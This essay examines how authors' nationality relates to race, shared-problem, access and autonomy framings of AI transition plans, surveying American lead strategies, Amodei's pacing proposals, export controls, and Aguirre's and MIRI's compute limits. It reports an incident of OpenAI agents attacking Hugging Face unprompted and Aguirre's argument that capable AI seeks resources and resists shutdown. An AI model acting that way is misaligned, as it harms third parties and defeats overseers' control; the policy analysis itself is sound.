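# Authors' nationality and the geopolitical framing of AI transition plans

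## What counts as a race framing, and what counts as an author's nationality

Governments, companies and researchers who plan for very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of problem they face. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's national AI strategy, opens with the line "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." A year later, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, China's president, Xi Jinping (2026), told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and no country's solo. These two texts could suggest that an author's country determines whether they describe AI development as a contest or a joint undertaking. Testing that idea on more texts requires defining "race" and "nationality" first, because each word can mean several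 things.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. A transition plan is a published proposal for how the world or one country should get from today's AI to superintelligence, or decide not to build it.

In *Beyond the Space Race*, the former American diplomat Max Scott points out that AGI has no universally agreed definition, which makes it an odd finish line for a race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article on the origins of race talk, the Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests use across many sectors of society.

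By a strict reading, neither of the two opening texts is a transition plan. Xi never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and his closest reference is a call for measures "to forestall loss of control". The introduction to the Action Plan mentions neither term. Both texts set out national positions, which form the background to more specific proposals.

### Four framings

A framing is an author's account of the main problem and what would solve it. Four framings recur in AI transition plans.

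Authors use a *race framing* when they present one country's or bloc's lead over a rival as a condition of a good outcome. For example, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*: "In the race to AGI, the free world's very survival will be at stake." Using the word "race" is not enough, since Scott uses it throughout his article to reject the idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, but *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing seldom use it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority" instead.

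Race framings also differ in what counts as winning. For Aschenbrenner, it is reaching superintelligence first. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan, has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer. Both men make a good outcome depend on coming out ahead, so both use a race framing, but Sacks's version is about market share and would make sense even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

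A *shared-problem framing* presents the main danger as common to all countries and joint action as the remedy. For example, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the foreign leaders in Shanghai held that AI's opportunities and challenges "know no borders" and that all parties should address them together. A framing must have both parts to qualify. Xi's line about the symphony doesn't qualify on its own because it mentions no danger, and a government might want cooperation purely for trade. His speech still qualifies because he elsewhere asks the whole international community for answers on security and human control. Concern about danger without a call for joint action doesn't qualify either. The White House promises to watch for unforeseen risks from AI, but it wants the American government at the forefront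 of evaluating them.

In a *development-access framing*, the main problem is unequal access to AI's benefits, computing power and rule-making. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese state website China.org.cn, clearly uses this framing when it says that developing countries watched "from the sidelines" while technologically advanced economies "set the rules of the road". (The Global South, in diplomatic usage, means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia.) Scott, writing from the American side, similarly warns of "historical cycles of dependency" in which some countries get the benefits and others the burdens.

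An *autonomy framing* presents dependence on foreign AI as the main problem and domestic or regional capacity as the remedy. A hypothetical plan would have this framing if it said, "Our hospitals run on models that another government can switch off, so we must build our own." According to a course page from Aalborg University in Denmark, lecturers assign Aschenbrenner's essay and ask students whether Denmark should align fully with the United States, pursue European strategic autonomy or look for a balance, and what dependence on AI means for security. These questions don't have an autonomy framing because they leave the answer open. A student would be using the framing only by choosing autonomy because of that dependence.

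Access and autonomy are easy to confuse because both concerns start from the complaint that control of AI is concentrated elsewhere. An author concerned with access wants a share of the technology and a say in the rules, while one concerned with autonomy wants to stop depending on what others have built. The White House's aim of having allies "building on American technology" partly addresses the concern about access but worsens the one about autonomy.

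A text can have more than one framing, as Xi's speech does. His second observation is about risk, early warning and human control, and his fourth is about helping poorer countries and preventing "new historical injustice in AI". The speech should therefore get both labels. If a count allows only one main label, the measures an author offers are a better guide than the number of sentences on each theme. Xi's specific pledges to other countries are training places, application centres and a weather-warning system. All of these widen access and none addresses loss of control, so the speech's main label would be development access.

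These labels describe what someone wrote, not a country's conduct or an author's motives. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reports that American restrictions have spurred China to build its own know-how, but Xi's speech is not an autonomy text because it never presents dependence on foreign AI as the problem. Financial News' *Xi Jinping Says AI Development Should Be a Symphony* (2026), a South Korean article, presents the speech as a signal that Xi intends an AI order under Chinese leadership. Transformer's article attributes some American race talk to firms seeking government contracts and looser regulation. Both readings may be correct, but they explain why an author chose a framing, and a reader who builds them into the label can no longer test them.

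### Framing and prescription

A paper can call the situation a race and still recommend almost anything. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the next few years of AI, describes a race at length but treats the ending called "Race" as the one to avoid. According to the summary in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the developers in the story press on because they believe that they will otherwise lose catastrophically to China. The story then splits into a "Slowdown" ending, which leads to beneficial AGI, and a "Race" ending, in which superintelligent machines come to dominate the galaxy.

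The same description can support a treaty. If two countries are racing and each is afraid to stop alone, an agreement that binds both is a natural remedy. *Against racing to AGI* makes a related argument. It quotes Aschenbrenner's passage as a good statement of the case for racing, but questions whether the winner could dominate the losers. It concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits at much smaller risk. The word "race" appears throughout this argument, so a reader who sorted papers by searching for that word would misclassify it.

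People who share the race framing also disagree about what to do, for example about export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Transformer reports that Amodei wants tighter controls, that the chipmaker Nvidia calls them "misguided", and that Sacks would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. All three base their arguments on American advantage, so a count of plans by framing would group them together despite their opposing recommendations.

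Scholars began warning about race language soon after it appeared. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written that November by two Cambridge researchers, treats race rhetoric as a risk in its own right. It considers the dangers of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looks for framings that would encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that falling behind is not the real danger for each country. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) adds an objection that bears on any classification, that a story with two contestants leaves out what third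 countries want. Such a story largely omits access and autonomy framings.

### Five meanings of nationality

An author's nationality may mean their birthplace, their citizenship, the country where they work, their employer's home country, or the government they address. These coincide for most authors but not for Aschenbrenner, so classifying him requires choosing one.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an encyclopedia entry copied to Kris Yotam's wiki, gives Aschenbrenner's birthplace as Germany, records that he went to school in Berlin, and describes him as a German AI researcher. Fortune (2025) calls him "German-born". Neither phrase settles what passport he holds. He studied at Columbia University in New York and spent about a year at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. The essay appeared two months later. He therefore worked in the United States, but his employer's home country is harder to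 state because he had left OpenAI and launched his hedge fund shortly after publication. As for the audience, Aschenbrenner complains that "the nation's leading AI labs" neglect security, and he asks whether "we" can maintain "our preeminence". The nation is the United States, and "we" means the free world under its lead.

A researcher has to define nationality before counting, because the result depends heavily on the definition. For example, a German-born author wrote one of the best-known essays arguing for an American-led victory. Classifying the essay by birthplace makes nationality look like a poor guide to framing, while classifying it by the author's workplace or audience makes it American and therefore evidence that nationality is a good guide.

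The most workable rule is to use *national affiliation*, the country an author works in when the plan appears. Title pages and staff biographies usually list it, it is tied to a date, and researchers don't have to guess anyone's citizenship. Under this rule, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh are British authors in 2018 because both worked at the University of Cambridge, regardless of where they were from. A team spread over several countries has several affiliations.

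The rule bundles several influences together. Someone who works in Washington or San Francisco probably also has an American employer, American colleagues and American readers. If American affiliation and race framing are correlated, any of these could be the reason. Authors whose nationality depends on how it is defined, such as immigrants, employees of foreign firms, and people who write for a government other than their own, are more informative. Aschenbrenner is one such author. His essay is consistent with the idea that where people work and whom they want to persuade matter more than where they grew up, but one case is not enough to support a general claim.

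### Government documents and private essays

This applies differently to governments. The Action Plan opens with a statement by President Trump, and three senior officials signed its introduction. Xi welcomed his guests "on behalf of the Chinese government and people". A government speaks for its country by definition, so it doesn't matter where the drafters of either text were born. When a government's framing matches its national position, that shows the state's policy, but it isn't evidence that individual Americans or Chinese think alike.

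A researcher's essay can depart from the government's line. Scott, who once represented the United States abroad, attacks the Action Plan by name. Differences like this among private authors from one country are the real test of how much nationality determines framing, because compatriots would mostly agree if it did. In official texts, the link between nationality and framing is automatic, so counting them together with private essays would overstate the link for private authors.

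Some texts fall between government and private authorship. The China.org.cn commentary appeared four days after Xi's speech and repeats his solo and symphony metaphor, his 5,000 training places and his warning about historical injustice, so treating it as an independent Chinese opinion would count the government twice. OpenAI sent its submission to the White House while officials were preparing the Action Plan. The submission mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and brings China into every policy proposal. It counts as private authorship because OpenAI is a private company and chose its own words, but it was written for an administration whose January 2025 executive order had already declared American dominance in AI to be the goal.

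## American plans that seek a democratic lead over China

OpenAI's submission and the Action Plan belong to a group of American proposals whose authors want the United States, or a coalition of democracies, to stay ahead of China in AI. The authors disagree about how close superintelligence is and what a lead is for, but they draw on a common argument. In full, it has five steps:

1. Very powerful AI will give the country that controls it a decisive military and economic advantage.
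2. An authoritarian state, which in practice means China, might get it first.
3. A democratic lead therefore protects freedom.
4. The lead also buys time for safety work, because a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken.
5. Agreement with China comes later, when the democracies can negotiate from strength.

The claims about advantage, China and freedom are enough to justify racing. The claim about time lets someone who fears losing control of AI support a race anyway.

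In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. Its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He thinks a country only three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

### How the plans use the argument

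Of these plans, Aschenbrenner's relies most on the idea that the winner of the AI race gains a decisive advantage. In *Situational Awareness* he predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will recognize the importance of AGI, and according to Transformer he calls for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy capacity to beat China. That spending makes sense only if the winner's advantage is enormous and lasting. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to have a long enough lead that it could give up part of it for safety work, and he would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear.

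The plan in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" depends more on what happens after the democracies pull ahead. He proposes an "entente strategy", which he credits to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to key chips. It would then use the economic benefits of AI as an incentive for other countries and its superior military as a threat. Transformer's summary is that countries would have to become liberal democracies to receive the benefits. Amodei asks for somewhat less. He wants other countries to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy, and its adversaries to give up competing with it. On either reading, the strategy needs countries outside the coalition to prefer this bargain to building their own AI, because otherwise the coalition would have only its military superiority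 to rely on.

Amodei specified the coalition's membership terms in June 2026. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI and reject AI-powered repression at home, but each would keep authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit any country willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but he also wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. The plan includes a good deal of joint action on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but it still has a race framing because that action takes place within a bloc that prioritizes its own lead.

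In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei makes buying time central to his case for a democratic lead. He considers a halt to AI development unrealistic but thinks modest slowing is possible. He argues that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment would hold them back for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. He expresses as much fear of autocracy as of accidents. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his warning of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" and his description of China as a "high-tech surveillance state".

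OpenAI's submission relies almost entirely on the claim that an American lead protects freedom. The company told the White House that the right policies would help "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's version. Transformer reports that OpenAI used its many references to China to justify faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. None of these requests depends on the idea that a lead would allow more time for safety. A reader could also accept OpenAI's argument about freedom and still doubt that it justifies looser copyright limits.

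The Action Plan's goal is the lead itself. Transformer describes the plan as a programme of wide adoption of American technology, fewer regulations, quicker infrastructure approvals and more AI purchases by the Department of Defense. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, finds little in it about global governance or about ethical risks beyond national security, and notes its preference for "trusted networks" of like-minded allies. The administration doesn't propose to use the lead for safety or give it up in exchange for an agreement with China.

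### Restricting chips or spreading them

People who want an American lead disagree most sharply over whether to sell chips to China. The case against selling took shape before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. Transformer reports that key officials later became convinced that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. Under those assumptions, even a short delay to China's progress would justify losing many sales.

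Several of President Trump's advisers rejected the assumptions behind these plans. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Export controls lose American firms customers and give Chinese firms a reason to build their own chip industry, and these long-run drawbacks matter more if AGI is not imminent. In that case, the better strategy is the one favoured by Sacks and Nvidia, which is to make as much of the world as possible dependent on American hardware and software.

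Much of the dispute over chip sales is about when powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives in two years, a Chinese chip industry that matures in ten hardly matters, but if it takes twenty, export controls may delay China at first and strengthen it later. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about chip sales because they have different forecasts.

Amodei rejects the aim to "diffuse our technology stack around the world." He regards it as a habit carried over from the internet and telecommunications, but thinks AI will reshape geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did. He attributes a major part of the American lead to export controls and wants Congress to extend them by passing two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. The two camps disagree mainly about whether China should be a customer, and they overlap elsewhere. Amodei would let chips flow freely among allies, and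 Davutoğlu lists export control among the Action Plan's priorities.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable and strikingly cheap model that both sides of the debate over chip controls could cite. If Chinese engineers could do so much with so little, the controls might be pointless. Amodei replied in a ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, that the cost of a model of a given quality had already been falling by roughly a factor of four each year, and that R1 fit that trend. He argued that access to chips still mattered because companies were spending more and more on training stronger models. This is a good answer to the charge that controls don't work, but it doesn't address the worry about a self-sufficient China.

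Export controls also have gaps. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, recorded in June 2026, the former White House official Chris McGuire discusses a loophole for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms, which officials had just closed, and another for chip factories, which they had not. The episode also covers a private letter from the Commerce Department to Anthropic restricting foreign access to its newest model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic took the model offline three days after its release. McGuire says the restrictions applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as users abroad. An ally considering Amodei's coalition would have reason to ask how dependable its benefits were.

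### What Amodei changed in September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet.

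Amodei proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

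Calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He used to treat time for safety as one benefit of a lead, but in this essay it is the main thing he wants.

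Amodei has also moved agreement with China to an earlier place in his plan. The entente strategy left it until the end, when adversaries had concluded that they could not win. He now says that his steps needn't happen strictly in order, and he describes four levels of possible agreement. According to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, these rise from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

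Amodei still frames AI development as a race, in which democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies avoid. If those projects escaped the risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

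Amodei's plan also keeps export controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei wants Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, pursue smugglers, and stop Chinese users from getting around the controls by logging in to data centres in other countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of a better one). In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and described his policy as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

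On Amodei's premises, a country can consistently be asked to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, although the New Indian Express columnist calls this a tension that he never resolves. If the lead limits how much time democracies can take, chip controls make room for the slowdown by widening the lead. Whether the lead is long enough can then be partly calculated.

### How much time the lead could buy

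Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the best available estimates suggest that the American lead is shorter than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, cites the research institute Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The article adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for a while before releasing them. On that estimate, the lead is about nine months, and using all of it to slow down would leave the United States with no lead.

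The lead would be longer if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones through distillation. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese counterparts. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half. Even stopping distillation completely would therefore produce a lead near the bottom of the range Amodei wants.

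Efforts to prevent distillation are unlikely to succeed completely. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's full reasoning offers limited protection, because researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding ability is especially hard to protect because customers can see every action a model takes when it edits files and runs tests on their machines, and a Chinese company can train on that record. Coding is also the skill AI needs to help build its successor, which is the prospect that worries Amodei.

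Some people think the United States can slow down without losing its lead, and they have a better argument for this than a promise to stop Chinese companies from copying. They point out that China's speed partly depends on America's, so a delay would not shorten the American lead by the full length of the delay. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They copy the outputs of American models, adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data after its price has dropped. Suppose these advantages are worth six months to China, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap would hardly change.

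ChinaTalk's author cautions that delaying a release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. A delay gives developers time to test a model before the public uses it, but the company already has the model and can use it to help research its successor. Limiting the computing power that companies use, or how far they let AI automate research, would more directly address recursive self-improvement, which is Amodei's main worry. Such limits would also reduce the American lead more than delaying releases would. ChinaTalk's author expects them to use up a sizable part of it, though probably not all.

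Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that measuring the American lead in months understates it. He sees the real advantage as the country's AI computing power, which is about nine times China's. As AI systems do more of the research, that computing power provides more researchers and experiments, as well as AI workers for the economy and the military. A country with this reserve could slow down and still speed up again later. Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its computing power when American companies can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The risk that export controls fail is why even someone who is relaxed about slowing down may want to keep chips out of China.

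Others have concluded that America needn't wait for a treaty. *America First* (2026), a Substack essay, assumes that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether that country could pace progress alone. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, likewise suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although its own ambitious plan puts international coordination first. The estimates behind this optimism are rough. ChinaTalk's author calls the evidence on distillation scarce, and an error of a few months in either direction would change the answer.

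It's also unclear what the lead consists of. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones need minerals, components, factories and trained engineers as well as software. An advantage on a benchmark may disappear with the next release. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the idea that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. In his comparison with swordsmen, Amodei assumes a gap of three years, several times the current one.

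A proponent could answer that recursive self-improvement would turn a gap of months into a gap of years. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the slowdown. In November Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If American companies obey such limits, they give up the process that would make a short lead decisive, and that process could favor China if Chinese companies don't obey them too.

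### China's possible responses

If the Chinese government expected to lose permanently, it might do something other than try to keep up. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. An overwhelming lead that Washington sees as a safety margin could make Beijing think it has little time left to act.

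In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang urge the United States to compete with China in chips and military technology. But they expect that if either country sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. Their plan centres on this standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also think the United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

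The plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is hard to classify. Weeks before it appeared, Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, greeted Trump's inauguration with a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. The parts of the plan about competition fit that slogan, but denying AI to terrorists addresses a shared problem, and deterrence fits neither framing. The three accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and so they doubt that anyone will allow a rival to obtain it. The plan also has a practical weakness, because deterrence works only if each government can tell when the other is close to superintelligence and can reach the right data centres in time.

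The New Indian Express columnist addresses the same question with a mathematical model of a race between two players, described in a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The model has four inputs: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these inputs, both players pause, both race, both would rather pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

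A column in The New Indian Express puts Amodei's essay in the last of these situations. He assumes that China won't stop and wants export controls to keep it from catching up. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. This finding concerns China's motives, and Amodei could reply that controls limit what China can do regardless of them. That reply is fair for an American slowdown, but it doesn't help with the global agreement he also seeks, which needs China's consent. By the columnist's count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

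China's first reaction was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson responded to Amodei by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS. These public statements suggest that the restrictions affect how Chinese officials read the offer to cooperate, though they don't show what the government would accept in private.

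Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assumes that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that slows both countries. Salib would give up this pressure in exchange for an agreement, whereas Amodei wants to maintain export controls during talks. If Salib is right about China, Amodei probably cannot have both a lasting American lead and a full agreement on pacing.

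### Would the leader slow down?

A lead makes AI safer only if the country that holds it is willing to use it to slow down. Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Trump dismissed calls for the government to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead, KPBS reports. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes his reason: "whoever wins AI wins". This is the claim about decisive advantage, which Trump took as a reason to go faster.

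The argument for a lead may be self-defeating. To win support for export controls and investment, its proponents have to persuade politicians that falling behind China would be a catastrophe. The more persuasive they are, the more reckless any slowdown looks. The New Indian Express reports that, in the KU Leuven model, the belief that the winner takes everything is the factor that most shrinks the range of agreements both sides could rationally accept.

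An American AI company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American competitors long before a Chinese company caught up. Amodei therefore wants the companies to agree on limits, which would require a waiver from antitrust law. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed with the need to pace frontier AI development.

Each side would also need to know that the other was complying. Evaluators embedded in the companies could monitor them. Between governments, Amodei's model for limiting how fast AI improves itself is the Cold War's SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions.

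Amodei answers doubts about willingness partly by citing his company's record. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its good example pushes competitors to behave better, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He concedes that this works best for the company in front and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead does too much harm, because it encourages others to race towards superintelligence while the safety standards it encourages them to copy are still "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

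Amodei's November proposals depend less on goodwill. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, so that every American company would have to slow down together. That would answer the objection about competition between companies. But Congress has heard for years that America must not fall behind, and the president, who would probably have to sign the law, calls slowing down a conspiracy.

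## American plans that reject the race

The plans for a democratic lead assume that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. Other Americans deny this, and argue that if nobody can control a superintelligent machine, an American one is as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. They work near the people they disagree with. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is in California. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, is in Berkeley, across the bay from Anthropic and OpenAI.

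### Why an uncontrollable technology has no winner

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) lists four ways a race to AGI could end. Agreement or outside force could stop it. One country could win and then stop the others. The racers could destroy each other's capacity to continue. Or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre thinks advocates of a lead, who are counting on one country winning, underestimate what that involves. Being first achieves little if a rival arrives a few months later, so the winner would have to stop its rivals from catching up. It could use military force or cyberattacks, which he expects would lead to war, or it could try to persuade or buy off its rivals, which he considers fanciful. Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, he thinks rivals would have a strong motive to strike first.

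That objection applies even if the winner can control its AI, but Aguirre also thinks the winner can't. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them line by line, and nobody knows how to make a system reliably care about what people want. Almost any goal also gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A superintelligence would also be far faster and more complex than the people overseeing it. Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, roughly that a controller needs as many adjustable settings as the system it controls has ways to vary, to argue that human overseers would have far too few.

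He concludes that the United States and China are competing over "which nation superintelligence gets first". Both Washington and the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of their countries. He takes hope from the late Cold War, when the two sides agreed to large arms reductions once they understood that nuclear winter would ruin even an attacker who suffered no retaliation.

Aguirre's claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled is plausible but unproven. He says that this impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact", but he concedes that the formal results are less rigorous than pure mathematics and that some differently built AI might be provably safe. Someone who thinks control is merely difficult could draw the opposite conclusion from his argument, that the most careful developer should build superintelligence first. Aguirre answers that racing leaves no room for careful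 work.

MIRI's case for a treaty rests on a weaker premise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They note that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. He and MIRI therefore disagree less about whether the danger is serious than about how long it would take to remove. Amodei wants an extra year or two, while MIRI's team thinks five years might not be enough and plans for a halt of decades. The team estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so it considers the American lead far too short to be useful.

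### Aguirre's limits on computing power

Aguirre would prevent superintelligence by limiting computation, because chips are easier to count than software. Developers could use no more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) to train a model, which would limit how capable it could become. They could run it no faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would limit how quickly it could think and act. No existing model had reached the training limit when he published the plan.

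Below these limits, Aguirre would rely on safety regulation and liability law. Companies that built AI combining high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had been careful. Systems that lacked one of these qualities could qualify for milder rules. He hopes this would steer companies towards "Tool AI", which helps people with medicine or science without replacing them.

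His example of how to introduce the limits begins in Washington:

1. Citing national security, the administration asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. Washington urges other countries to follow and warns that it may lift the pause if they don't.
2. Within about a year, an American agency registers large training runs, and chipmakers add controls to their hardware.
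3. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories negotiate a treaty. They create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.
4. Chips report their use directly to the new agency, which can propose tighter or looser limits as the technology changes.

The controls would work much like the locks on a stolen phone. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that it uses to sign messages. A supervisor can send the chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The chip can also require a new licence after a set amount of computation, so the supervisor can switch it off by withholding the licence. Aguirre thinks this is practical because only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips.

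The locks work only if manufacturers install them, however, so China would have to impose them on its own chipmakers.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. DeepSeek used about four times that much to train R1, so the treaty would have ruled out training a model that was already ten months old. The team chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. People could keep using existing models but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

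Governments would also have to find the chips and, within 120 days, move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared and monitored site. The treaty can mostly leave small owners alone because 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need roughly two years to reach the ban's threshold.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or reduce the computation needed to train it. The computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, too little to require approval. To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. MIRI's team says it dislikes restricting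 research but sees no other way to make the limits last.

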